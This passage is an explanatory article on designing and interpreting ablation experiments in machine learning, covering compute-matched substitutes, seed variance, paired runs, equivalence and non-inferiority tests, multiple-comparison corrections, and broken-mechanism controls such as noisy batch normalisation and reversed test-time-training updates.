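Total parameters: 0.933 million (image network and final classifier) + 1.475 million + a few thousand for normalisation ≈ 2.411 million

They counted computation in multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which is one multiplication and one addition. The block applies every weight at each position of a 7-by-7 grid, which makes 49 times per image:

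Block computation: 1.475 million × 49 ≈ 72.3 million MACs

Total computation: 54.9 million + 72.3 million ≈ 127.2 million MACs

The full design has 2.438 million parameters and needs 129.9 million MACs. The substitute has 1.1 percent fewer parameters and needs 2.1 percent less computation, and it cannot match the full design exactly on both. Widening the block by about 23 channels would close the parameter gap, but closing the computation gap would take about 48, which would add too many parameters.

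Both gaps are small because the experts also apply each weight at 49 positions, so the two designs do about the same amount of computation per parameter. However, the published totals add up only if all four experts run on every image, although the router uses just two. Software that skipped the unused experts would save about 29 million MACs, and the plain block would no longer match the experts in computation.

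### What the ultrasound audit found

Song and colleagues trained six designs on their main dataset of 4,403 images, using the same ten seeds for each, and compared the results seed by seed. They also varied the loss. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification. The evidential loss trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, which also gives a measure of uncertainty. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes.

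| Design | Loss | Parameters (millions) | MACs (millions) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Evidential | 2.438 | 129.9 | 0.790 |
| Full | Cross-entropy | 2.438 | 129.9 | 0.789 |
| Router and experts only | Evidential | 2.121 | 112.7 | 0.785 |
| Plain block, width 1,280 | Evidential | 2.411 | 127.2 | 0.778 |
| Plain block, width 1,280 | Cross-entropy | 2.411 | 127.2 | 0.783 |
| Plain block, width 256 | Cross-entropy | 1.229 | 69.4 | 0.789 |

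The full evidential design had the highest average, but the narrow plain block came within 0.002 of it with half the parameters. Scores for a single design typically varied by between 0.01 and 0.02 from seed to seed, as much as the designs differed. The team had decided in advance to accept an alternative as no worse only if the results ruled out a loss of 0.01 or more. All five comparisons were inconclusive, so the audit showed neither that the extra parts improve accuracy nor that a plain block is just as accurate.

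The result on a second dataset of 16,520 images was also inconclusive. With the evidential loss used in both models, the plain block scored 0.927 and the full design scored 0.912. Replacing the full design with the plain block lowered the score by 0.012 on the first dataset and raised it by 0.015 on the second.

The gate did very little in the trained models because the two branches it chose between almost always agreed. Song and colleagues forced the gate in three of these models to use only the shared branch or only the experts. The two settings gave different answers for 1.0 percent of images, and macro-F1 was 0.786 and 0.788, against 0.787 with the gate working normally. Because this test was post hoc, the team also retrained the design without the gate, the shared branch, the region weighting and the auxiliary classifier. Macro-F1 fell by 0.0055, with a 90 percent interval from a loss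 of 0.0145 to a gain of 0.0036. Even a clear result would not have shown what the gate contributed, because the team removed all four parts at once.

The evidential loss did seem to improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Expected calibration error measures the average gap, and on the main dataset it was 0.051 to 0.060 for the three evidential models and 0.077 to 0.085 for the three cross-entropy models. The team then gave every model the same simple correction, temperature scaling. It divides the model's class scores by one number T before converting them to probabilities:

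p = softmax(z / T)

Here z is the list of class scores. The team fitted T for each model on images set aside for this purpose. A larger T makes the model less confident without changing which class comes first. After scaling, the error was 0.025 to 0.031 for the cross-entropy models and 0.039 to 0.044 for the evidential ones. This reversed the earlier order, so fitting T had improved calibration more than the special loss had. On the second dataset, the plain cross-entropy model was better calibrated even before scaling.

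One result favoured the full design. A medical classifier should notice images unlike those it trained on, so the team mixed in fetal scans and measured how often a model rated a fetal scan as less familiar than an ordinary test image. The full evidential design scored 0.960 and the plain cross-entropy model 0.936. That gap triggered the audit's veto on the plain model as a safe replacement. But the plain block with the evidential loss scored 0.961, so the advantage more likely comes from the loss than from the routing. With lung scans and the second dataset, the veto did not recur.

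Song and colleagues recommend the plain cross-entropy model with temperature scaling for images like those in training, and keep the full design as a reference. The public image collections did not identify patients, so images of the same patient may be in both the training and test data.

### When matching moves the credit

In the ultrasound audit, matching did not show which part of the design accounted for the accuracy. An earlier comparison pointed to a different part than the one first credited. In 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network of fully connected layers. In an MLP, each connection has one weight, and each unit applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the sum of its inputs. In a KAN, each connection has its own learnable curve, made of polynomial pieces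 that join smoothly (a B-spline).

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, objected that existing comparisons had matched neither parameters nor FLOPs, and worked out formulas for both. If the curve has G intervals and its pieces have degree K, then for each connection, leaving out small terms:

KAN parameters = G + K + 3

KAN FLOPs = 9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3

An MLP connection has 1 parameter and needs 2 FLOPs, while a KAN connection with G = 5 and K = 3 has 11 parameters and needs 262 FLOPs. Matching parameters therefore gives the KAN about 12 times as much computation, and matching computation gives the MLP about 12 times as many parameters. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) compared an MLP and a KAN with almost the same number of parameters, but the MLP needed about 1.63 million FLOPs and the KAN more than 52.9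 million.

Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs at equal parameter counts and at equal FLOPs. On eight formula-fitting tasks, the KAN did better on seven at equal parameter counts. At equal FLOPs, it did better on two, worse on one and roughly the same on the rest. The MLP did better on most other tasks, including all eight image datasets.

They then gave the MLP learnable B-splines as its activation functions. This MLP matched or beat the KAN on every formula task. It also drew level with the KAN on two of the general machine-learning datasets, where the KAN had been ahead. On those two datasets, it made no significant difference whether the spline came before or after the weights, or whether each connection had its own curve. The KAN's advantage in fitting formulas therefore seems to come from the splines rather than from the new arrangement of the network. Splines hardly helped the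 MLP on images.

The evidence is a little rough. Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test score during training and plotted the best results over many settings, but didn't report how much scores varied between seeds. Picking the best test score inflates the results on both sides of the comparison, and not necessarily by the same amount.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes proofs that each kind of network can be rewritten as the other under mild conditions, which supports the view that a KAN is a kind of MLP. But the equivalent MLP can be much larger. A KAN of width W and depth L needs on the order of GW²L parameters, while the equivalent MLP needs on the order of G²W⁴L. With G = 5 and W = 10, that is 500 parameters per layer for the KAN and 250,000 for the MLP, so two designs that can represent the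 same functions may still differ greatly in what they can do at a given size.

*Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that KANs did much better than MLPs. In predicting the cubes of numbers, its KAN had a mean squared error of 15.3, compared with 2,599.6 for its MLP, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. This fits Yu and colleagues' explanation, since a spline made of cubic pieces can reproduce a cube exactly. But the paper compares a KAN with an ordinary MLP, so it can't separate the spline's effect from that of the rest of the design. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found its best MLP slightly but consistently more accurate than its best KAN. The MLP was also much larger, so the researchers shrank it until the parameter counts were comparable. The shrunken MLPs that held up best kept all 11 hidden layers,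 and depth is another difference that matching parameter counts doesn't control.

### Can language models propose the right ablations?

To choose a good substitute, researchers have to guess what else might explain the gain, and some have begun to test whether language models can make such guesses. In the benchmark by Abramovich and Chechik, a model plays either an author or a reviewer. As an author, it reads a paper up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations, which a panel of language models compares with those the paper reports. As a reviewer, it reads a whole submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with those the submission's actual reviewers requested.

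The best model tested, GPT-5.4, found 52 percent of the ablations in the author role and 37 percent in the reviewer role, or 45 percent on average. About a third of its proposals matched a real ablation. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.35. Running the model as an agent, with tools and several steps, did not help. Newer models have appeared since and may do better.

Models were better at proposing removals than replacements. This is a serious weakness here, because 59 percent of the ablations in the author task modify a component rather than delete it, and every matched control is a replacement. When the models proposed a modification, they often suggested changing a numerical setting instead of replacing the component with something meaningful.

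Ten doctoral students who each planned ablations for one paper reached an F1 score of 0.66, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark could penalise a model for good ideas that the authors never had, so Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, and only 7 of the other 47 would have been valuable additions. The scoring panel agreed only moderately with human judges. A high score would show that a model can predict the ablations that authors run and reviewers request, but these may not include the control that would expose a wrong explanation.

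## How many training runs are enough, and when is no difference a finding?

Once the memory team has chosen a substitute for its module, it trains both designs several times and compares the average scores. Because no two training runs turn out alike, the averages will differ slightly even if the module does nothing, and they may match even if it helps. The ultrasound audit trained every design ten times, and its results still did not show whether the extra parts improved accuracy. The number of runs a team needs depends on how much scores vary between runs and on how small a difference the team wants to detect or rule out.

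### What changes from run to run

Besides the initial weights and the data order, the seed often sets random choices such as which units dropout switches off. Scores also depend on which examples end up in the training and test sets, on the settings a tuning search finds, and on the hardware. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. For each source of randomness in training, they trained a network 200 times, varying only that source.

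The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance in scores. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order or repeating the tuning search. On one task, scores varied even with every seed fixed, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Results also differed between models of graphics processor (GPU), though the researchers did not measure by how much. The total variation was of the same order of magnitude as the improvements that papers on these tasks reported.

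Many papers vary only the initial weights. Their runs share one data split and one set of tuned settings, so the scores are correlated. Let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, and let ρ be the correlation between runs. For k runs:

variance of the average = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Averaging 100 runs divides the variance by 100 if the correlation between runs, ρ, is 0, but only by about 2 if ρ is 0.5, and further runs then barely help. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, varying only the initial weights never reduced the variance more than about two fully independent runs would. Varying everything except the tuning search was equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, with no extra compute. Comparing two designs on the same data split cancels some of their shared error, but the result still describes only that split.

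### One training run, one observation

A claim about a design covers all the models that training might produce from it, so each training run counts as one observation. Testing a model on 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 measures that model more precisely but still provides only one observation of the design. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such measurements as independent. Its example is a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and then analyzes them as a million experiments.

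Repeated tests of one trained model have the same limitation. *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) describes a network that applies a randomly chosen layer at each step, even after training, so the same model scores slightly differently each time. The paper reports the spread over three tests of a fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model), which is 0.03 points on one Sudoku task. This spread does not measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again. The paper reports a spread of exactly zero for its ordinary image classifier, which makes no random choices during testing, but training that classifier again with another seed would almost certainly change its score.

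Randomness during testing can still mislead, and researchers should measure it separately. The robotics study *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* did this by rerunning failed attempts without the corrector, as a placebo. On the one task where correction clearly helped, 63.5 percent of failed attempts succeeded when rerun with the corrector, and 43.2 percent succeeded when rerun without it. These figures describe one trained corrector. Across three training seeds, the corrector's net benefit on that task ranged from 13.4 to 17.4 percentage points.

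### How much language models vary

Language models cost so much to train that researchers often train each design only once. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this, and estimated the variance without repeating full runs. It took a model with 1.6 billion parameters at 90 percent of its training and finished it three times on different data. The three versions averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tests. They shared their initial weights and most of their training data, so this spread probably understates the variation between full training runs.

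Other teams have repeated full training runs, mostly with small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally followed the same course, with some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. A team therefore can't safely use an estimate of seed variance from a model of another size.

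How much results vary between training runs can depend on the setup, as two studies of pre-pretraining show. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial data, such as strings of interleaved brackets, before it sees ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated each setup three times and found that in some setups the technique helped in one run and hurt in another. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) got much steadier results with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose average over ten tests rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three different seeds. They point to their large training batches, which make weight updates less noisy, but the two studies also differ in model size and in what they measured.

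Results from the same three seeds were inconsistent about the mechanism. Earlier researchers had attributed the gain to structure that a model learns from the brackets and carries over to grammar. On BLiMP, the test of grammatical sentences, the changes were −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. A team that trained with only one seed could have reported support for this explanation if it had used the third, or evidence against it if it had used the first.

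The grammar scores also fluctuated within a single run. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the final checkpoint with the average of six checkpoints from the second half of training, for 12 combinations of model size and training data. In half of the combinations, pre-pretraining appeared to raise the score under one method and lower it under the other. Averaging checkpoints smooths out this noise, but six checkpoints from one run still count as one observation of the design.

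### Pairing runs by seed

Some seeds give both designs higher scores, and a team can remove part of this shared variation by comparing the designs seed by seed. Suppose the memory team's scores, in seed order, are 72.4, 71.5 and 72.1 with the module and 70.3, 69.4 and 70.3 without it. The second seed gives the lowest score both with and without the module. The gains for each seed are 2.1, 2.1 and 1.8, which vary much less than the scores.

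The average gain is 2.0 whether or not the team pairs the runs, but pairing makes the estimate more precise. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. Here it runs from 0.9 to 3.1 if the team treats the six runs as unrelated, and from 1.6 to 2.4 if it pairs them. Pairing also narrows the interval around the 1.8-point gain in Yamaguchi and colleagues' published averages, from about ±0.5 to ±0.3.

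If each design has n runs with standard deviation σ, and ρ is now the correlation between the two designs' scores at the same seed, then:

variance of the average difference = (2σ²/n) × (1 − ρ)

Pairing therefore helps only when the shared seed gives the two runs something in common. Entering the same seed in both programs may not be enough, because if the module draws random numbers for its own weights, every later draw changes. The rest of the network may then start from different weights and see the data in a different order. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends generating the shared randomness once, reusing it for both versions, and giving each version a separate source for its own random choices. If the scores are still uncorrelated, pairing slightly widens the interval, because five differences give a less reliable estimate of the variation than ten separate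 scores.

### A calculation with five runs

Suppose the team replaces the module with a plain block of equal size to test whether the block does as well. The team trains each design five times, without pairing the runs, and each design's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, roughly as in the three runs above.

Standard error of the difference = √(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5) ≈ 0.32

95 percent interval = measured difference ± 2.31 × 0.32 ≈ measured difference ± 0.73

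The factor 2.31 comes from Student's t distribution, which is used because the team estimated the standard deviation from only ten runs. If the two averages are identical, the interval runs from −0.73 to +0.73. The module could still be 0.7 points better or worse than the block, so even a measured difference of zero does not show that the designs are within 0.5 points of each other.

### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

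Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. In this example, a module that is really 0.5 points better than the block would produce a significant result less than a third of the time. The chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called power, and raising it to the conventional 80 percent would take about 16 runs per design. With only five, a non-significant result is likely whether or not the module helps.

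In Yamaguchi and colleagues' grammar scores, for example, the three changes average +0.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −1.3 to +1.8, so these runs alone do not rule out an improvement of more than a point. Yamaguchi and colleagues are suitably careful in reporting "no consistent evidence" for the grammar explanation, which they base on many combinations of model and data.

Single runs are even less reliable. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons using the variances they had measured, and counted a design as better if its score was higher by at least the size of a typical published improvement. With one run of each design, this rule missed about 75 percent of meaningful improvements and gave false positives about 10 percent of the time. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold missed about 90 percent of meaningful improvements, because the threshold was too high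 for such precise averages.

They propose instead to estimate how often design A beats design B when both run on the same data split. A counts as better if the confidence interval for this probability lies wholly above 0.5 and reaches above 0.75. In the simulations, this cut the misses to about 30 percent, with about 5 percent false positives. For independent, normally distributed scores, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 0.95 standard deviations, or 0.48 points in the memory example. The rule still needs enough runs. The design with the module scored higher than the one without it in all three comparisons, but this would happen one time in eight even if the module were useless.

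### How to show that two designs are equivalent

To claim that the plain block is as good as the module, the team must decide before seeing the results how large a difference it would ignore. This is called the equivalence margin. If the margin is 0.5 points, the team runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the module is at least 0.5 points better and one against the possibility that it is at least 0.5 points worse. With a 5 percent error rate for each test, both succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and +0.5.

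With five runs per design, the 90 percent interval is the measured difference ± 0.59, so the test fails even if the measured difference is zero. The table shows how this changes with more runs if the estimated standard deviation stays at 0.5.

| Runs per design | Standard error | 95 percent interval | 90 percent interval | Largest measured difference that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | ±1.13 | ±0.87 | None |
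| 5 | 0.32 | ±0.73 | ±0.59 | None |
| 10 | 0.22 | ±0.47 | ±0.39 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 0.17 | ±0.34 | ±0.28 | 0.22 |

The team can work out the number of runs in advance. If the designs are truly equal, the normal approximation for 80 percent power with a margin Δ is:

n ≈ 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ² = 2 × 0.25 × 8.57 / 0.25 ≈ 17.1

The first number in the brackets gives each test a 5 percent error rate. The second allows a 10 percent chance of failing on each side, or 20 percent in total. Rounding up gives 18 runs per design. If the module's true advantage is 0.25 points, the team needs about 50 runs per design, because the difference is still within the margin but closer to its edge.

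One of Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter runs took about 1,136 GPU hours, so 36 such runs would take about 41,000 GPU hours, or three and a half months on the 16 GPUs they report. Pairing runs by seed roughly halves the number needed if scores at the same seed have a correlation of 0.5.

Often the team only needs to know that the simpler design is not appreciably worse. A non-inferiority test checks only this, and the ultrasound audit used one with a margin of 0.01. With the numbers used here, the test takes about 13 runs per design instead of 18.

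A finding of equivalence is informative only if the margin is small relative to the module's gain. If the module's gain over the original design is 2 points and the plain block comes within 0.5 points of the module, the block reproduces at least three-quarters of the gain, and recall might still account for the rest. A margin of 2 points would be too wide, because a model with no module might also pass.

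The robotics study set its equivalence margin at 5 percentage points, more than a third of the 13.5-point benefit it found on its one responsive task. The timer that replaced the monitor counted as equivalent by this rule, but the 90 percent interval for the difference excluded zero, so the timer was probably slightly worse than the monitor. For the comparison between the learned corrector and a scripted retreat with a timer, only one of the four relevant intervals fell inside the margin. The paper therefore reports "no difference detected" rather than equivalence.

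### Lucky runs

A team that tries many variants and reports the best one will overestimate it, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 designs are equally good, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each gets one run. On average, the best score will be about 0.9 points above the true mean. With 50 designs, the gap will be about 1.1 points.

Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, found that the gain from their best configuration disappeared when they repeated the run. Their system tries to improve a detector of faked medical images without changing its weights. In each of 20 rounds, it uses the detector's errors on 40 new labelled images to revise stored notes and image-analysis tools, keeping only revisions that pass a separate check. The best of the 47 finished configurations scored 87.0 percent on the main test of 200 images, compared with 79.5 percent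 for the detector without any learning. Repeating that configuration with two other streams of learning images gave scores of 76.5 and 74.5 percent, so the mean over three seeds was 79.3 percent. These seeds varied the learning images rather than the training of a network, but picking the best run has the same effect.

The three-run mean of 79.3 includes the original run, which stood out for its high score of 87.0. The two new runs average 75.5, four points below the control. Neither average is precise, since the 95 percent interval around the three-run mean is about ±17 points. The repeats show that the original score was poor evidence of an improvement, but they do not show that this configuration is equivalent to no learning.

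Chen and Feng describe another configuration, which combines three separate reviews of the errors, as a genuine improvement. It averaged 84.0 over two seeds. The first run's 86.5 was already one of the best scores in the study, and the new run scored 81.5, only four images out of 200 better than the control. On a larger test of 2,000 images, the configuration scored 87.9 percent and the control 76.5 percent. The larger test makes a real improvement in the tested system very likely, but it cannot replace more training runs.

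The remedy is to retrain the winning variant with new seeds and leave the original run out of the new average. The robotics researchers similarly tested their unchanged system on new scenes, with five times as many trials as in development. Its average benefit across four tasks fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points.

### When a paper reports many ablations

Each ablation is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. If a team tests 20 useless components at the 5 percent level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference.)

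The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Suppose five ablations give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are significant. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold is 0.01. Three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.018 is below 3 × 0.01 but 0.045 is above 4 × 0.01.

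Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. In the memory example, detecting a 0.5-point difference takes about 16 runs per design for a single test, but about 24 per design with a Bonferroni correction for five tests. A result that loses significance after correction is even weaker evidence of "no effect" than an ordinary non-significant result. Claims of equivalence need correction too, because each one adds another chance of error. The robotics study applied no correction to its eight component ablations, and acknowledges that wider intervals could overturn its equivalence verdicts.

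No formula can correct for choices a team makes after seeing its results, such as which test to emphasise or which runs to discard. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends stating in advance the main comparison and the rules for excluding runs, then reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones, and the number of runs that crashed. If the memory module makes one training run in twenty fail, an average over the surviving runs leaves out that drawback.

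## How can the mechanism be broken while the component stays?

A plain block of equal size lacks the memory module's ability to recall, but it also has a different shape and may be easier or harder to train. A broken-mechanism control avoids most of these extra differences. Researchers keep the module, disable only the process that supposedly produces the gain, and train the altered model from scratch.

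The memory team could let the module store passages as usual but make it return passages from a different document, chosen at random each time. The module keeps its parameters and does the same arithmetic, but the network can no longer use it to recall anything. The averages so far were 72 with the module and 70 without it.

| Average with the altered module | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| 72 | The network gets the whole gain without recall |
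| 71 | Recall accounts for about half of the gain |
| 70 | The gain depends on recall |
| 67 | The irrelevant passages do harm, so the drop overstates what recall contributes |

A gain that remains after the alteration is easier to interpret than one that disappears. If the altered models still average 72, over enough seeds to rule out a meaningful difference, the network does not need recall to reach that score. The normal model may still use recall, because the altered models may have learned another way to reach 72. If the average falls, the team has to check whether the alteration did damage beyond stopping recall.

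Both readings assume that the alteration stops the process and that training cannot bring it back. A 2018 experiment on batch normalisation meets these conditions fairly well. A 2026 experiment on layers that learn while processing input does not, although it included retraining.

### Adding the shift back to batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and standard deviation over the examples in a batch, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported in *Batch Normalization* that it let a leading image classifier reach its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

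In Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation, each layer learns from the outputs of the layers before it. Those earlier layers change at every training step, so the later layer has to keep readjusting to new inputs. They defined internal covariate shift as the change in the distribution of a network's internal values caused by changes in its parameters during training. Normalisation fixes the mean and variance of those values, which should reduce the shift and so speed up training.

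Removing batch normalisation cannot test this explanation, because it removes the stable inputs along with everything else the technique does. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) kept the normalisation layers but destroyed the stability by adding random noise to each layer's output. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and they drew a new noise distribution at every training step, so the inputs to the next layer kept shifting.

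They trained a standard convolutional network, VGG, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Ordinary batch normalisation raised test accuracy from 80 to 83 percent and made training much faster. The network with noisy batch normalisation trained almost as well as the ordinary version, and much better than the network without normalisation. Yet its internal distributions were visibly less stable than those of the network without normalisation, so the gain did not depend on the stability that was supposed to explain it.

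Two details make this a good control. Santurkar and colleagues plotted the distributions to check that the alteration had worked, and they kept changing the noise unpredictably, so no fixed setting of the weights could cancel it. If they had added the same constant at every step, the network could have learned to subtract it, for example by adjusting β, and its inputs would have been stable again.

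The experiment does seem to support a narrower version of the old explanation, in which batch normalisation protects a network from large shifts that someone imposes on it. When the researchers added the same noise to the network without normalisation, it failed to train. Each normalisation layer probably removes some of the noise that entered before it, while in the plain network the noise can build up from layer to layer. But even without added noise, the plain network trained worse than the noisy normalised one.

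Santurkar and colleagues also proposed a measure of internal covariate shift, which the 2015 paper had lacked. It is based on gradients. A gradient is the list of numbers that tells a layer how to change its weights. For layer i:

shift = ‖G − G′‖

Here G is the layer's gradient before the earlier layers update, and G′ is its gradient on the same batch afterwards. If the earlier layers' updates do not disturb layer i, G and G′ are equal and the shift is zero. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as networks without it, and often more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer network with no nonlinear operations. Without normalisation, this network had almost no shift throughout training. With normalisation, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network still learned far better.

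### The smoother-loss explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation helps by making the loss smoother. We can picture the loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. The gradient gives the direction of steepest descent at the current position. The smoother the landscape, the longer that direction stays accurate as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps.

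They measured this by moving along the gradient from various points in training and recording how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed by close to a hundred times as much in the plain network as in the normalised one. They also proved a bound for one normalised layer:

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [‖g‖² − (1/m)(sum of g)² − (1/m)(g · ŷ)²]

Here g is the gradient with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples without normalisation, ĝ is the same gradient with normalisation, ŷ is the list of normalised outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs before normalisation. The two subtracted terms cannot be negative, so the bracket is never larger than ‖g‖². The factor in front shrinks the bound further when σ is larger than γ, which the researchers say is common in practice. Smaller gradients mean the loss changes more slowly.

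The smoothness account has not been put through the kind of test that the 2015 account failed. Researchers would have to keep batch normalisation, make the loss rough again and see whether the gain disappeared. Santurkar and colleagues instead tried other ways of normalising, which divide by different kinds of average and do not hold the distribution steady. Networks that used these methods had larger shifts than networks with no normalisation, but they trained about as well as networks with batch normalisation and their loss was about as smooth. This is more evidence against the 2015 account. It fits the smoothness account, but it would also fit any other benefit that all these techniques share.

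*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that batch normalisation helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. It points out that weight normalisation, which makes this separation directly, speeds up training in a similar way.

*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a later account of residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input. On this account, batch normalisation gives most blocks little influence early in training, so the network at first behaves like a much shallower one, which makes the loss smooth. The researchers who proposed this removed batch normalisation and got similar results by imitating the effect with a different initialisation or an extra multiplier on each block. Santurkar and colleagues had left residual networks out of their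 study because such networks seem to provide some of the same benefits as batch normalisation. Smoothness may therefore result from simpler causes that differ between designs. The noise experiment doesn't rule out any of these accounts.

### Layers that learn while they read

Test-time training (TTT) layers are an alternative to attention. An attention layer keeps a record of every earlier token, which becomes expensive in long texts. A TTT layer has a record of fixed size, namely the weights of a small network f inside the layer, and it changes those weights as it reads. Researchers call them fast weights. In the simplest version, the layer does three things with each token:

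1. It turns the token into three lists of numbers, a key k, a value v and a query q.
2. It takes one gradient step on the fast weights to bring f(k) closer to v.
3. It feeds q to the updated network and passes f(q) on to the rest of the model.

The second step is the inner loop. Ordinary training, the outer loop, sets everything that stays fixed while the model processes its input, including the starting values of the fast weights and the projections that produce k, v and q.

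The usual explanation is that the layer works as a memory. The inner loop stores which value belongs to which key, and the query retrieves the value. Following this explanation, designers have given f more layers and the inner loop better optimisers so that the memory stores its pairs more accurately.

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tried to break the storage by reversing the sign of the inner gradient, so that each step pushed f(k) away from v. They trained the models from scratch with this gradient ascent. In a separate test of retrieval, they fed f the key instead of the query. They used a 760-million-parameter language model, a model that predicts a scene from new viewpoints, and an image classifier.

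| Inner loop | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | New views, decibels (higher is better) | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

None of the changes did much harm. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the small improvements do not show that gradient ascent is better than descent. But ascent trains a memory to do the opposite of what it should, so it ought to have made the results far worse if TTT layers worked by memorising. Liu and colleagues concluded that they do not.

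The key-for-query result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the swap removes the separate query but leaves retrieval possible. A layer that looks up the current token's key can still find earlier tokens with similar keys and return their values, and the outer loop can train the keys to work for both storage and lookup. Liu and colleagues say they retrained the ascent models but don't say whether they retrained the models with swapped queries.

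They also found that taking more inner steps in a trained model fitted the values better but made its predictions worse. They acknowledge that this can happen simply because the model was trained with a different number of steps.

### Rewriting the inner loop as attention

Liu and colleagues propose that a TTT layer is really a form of linear attention, the cheaper of the two kinds of attention in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Their derivation applies when the last layer of f is a plain matrix W, so that f(x) = W h(x), where h stands for all the earlier layers. One gradient step with step size η adds one term to W:

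W ← W + u h(k)ᵀ, where u = −η × (gradient of the inner loss with respect to f(k))

After t tokens, W is its starting value W₀ plus the sum of these terms. Feeding in a query gives:

f(q) = W₀ h(q) + Σ uᵢ (h(kᵢ) · h(q))

Each earlier token contributes a vector uᵢ, weighted by how well its transformed key matches the transformed query. Linear attention has the same form. If the inner loop also updates the earlier layers, h changes from token to token, but the sum keeps the same form. Liu and colleagues extend the result to inner loops with momentum.

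The algebra is sound, but it does not rule out a memory. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) describes linear attention itself as an associative memory, a matrix that stores values under keys. The derivation also covers cases that behave quite differently. For some inner losses, uᵢ depends on what the fast weights already contain, unlike in ordinary linear attention.

Liu and colleagues removed the extra machinery of a TTT layer from the language model in six steps, ending with plain linear attention. Perplexity rose from 16.43 to 16.80 overall. It was lowest, at 15.93, after the first step, which restricted the inner loop to the last layer of f. They report that the full model beats linear attention by 0.87 perplexity and, on new views, by 0.24 decibels, but both margins are for this simplified version. The original model wins by 0.37 perplexity and 0.21 decibels, and on images it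 scores 79.34 percent to linear attention's 79.54.

Almost all of the 0.87 comes from the last step, which removed an operation that evens out the strength of each update across directions. Perplexity was still 15.97 before that step. So, at least on language, a deeper memory and a more elaborate inner optimiser contributed little.

### Ascent can compute what descent computed

The language model and the image classifier both use a dot-product inner loss, −v · f(k), which is low when the output points in the same direction as the value. For this loss, retraining can undo the switch to ascent. Suppose the memory is a single matrix W, and the network multiplies the memory's output by a learned matrix P. The two update rules are:

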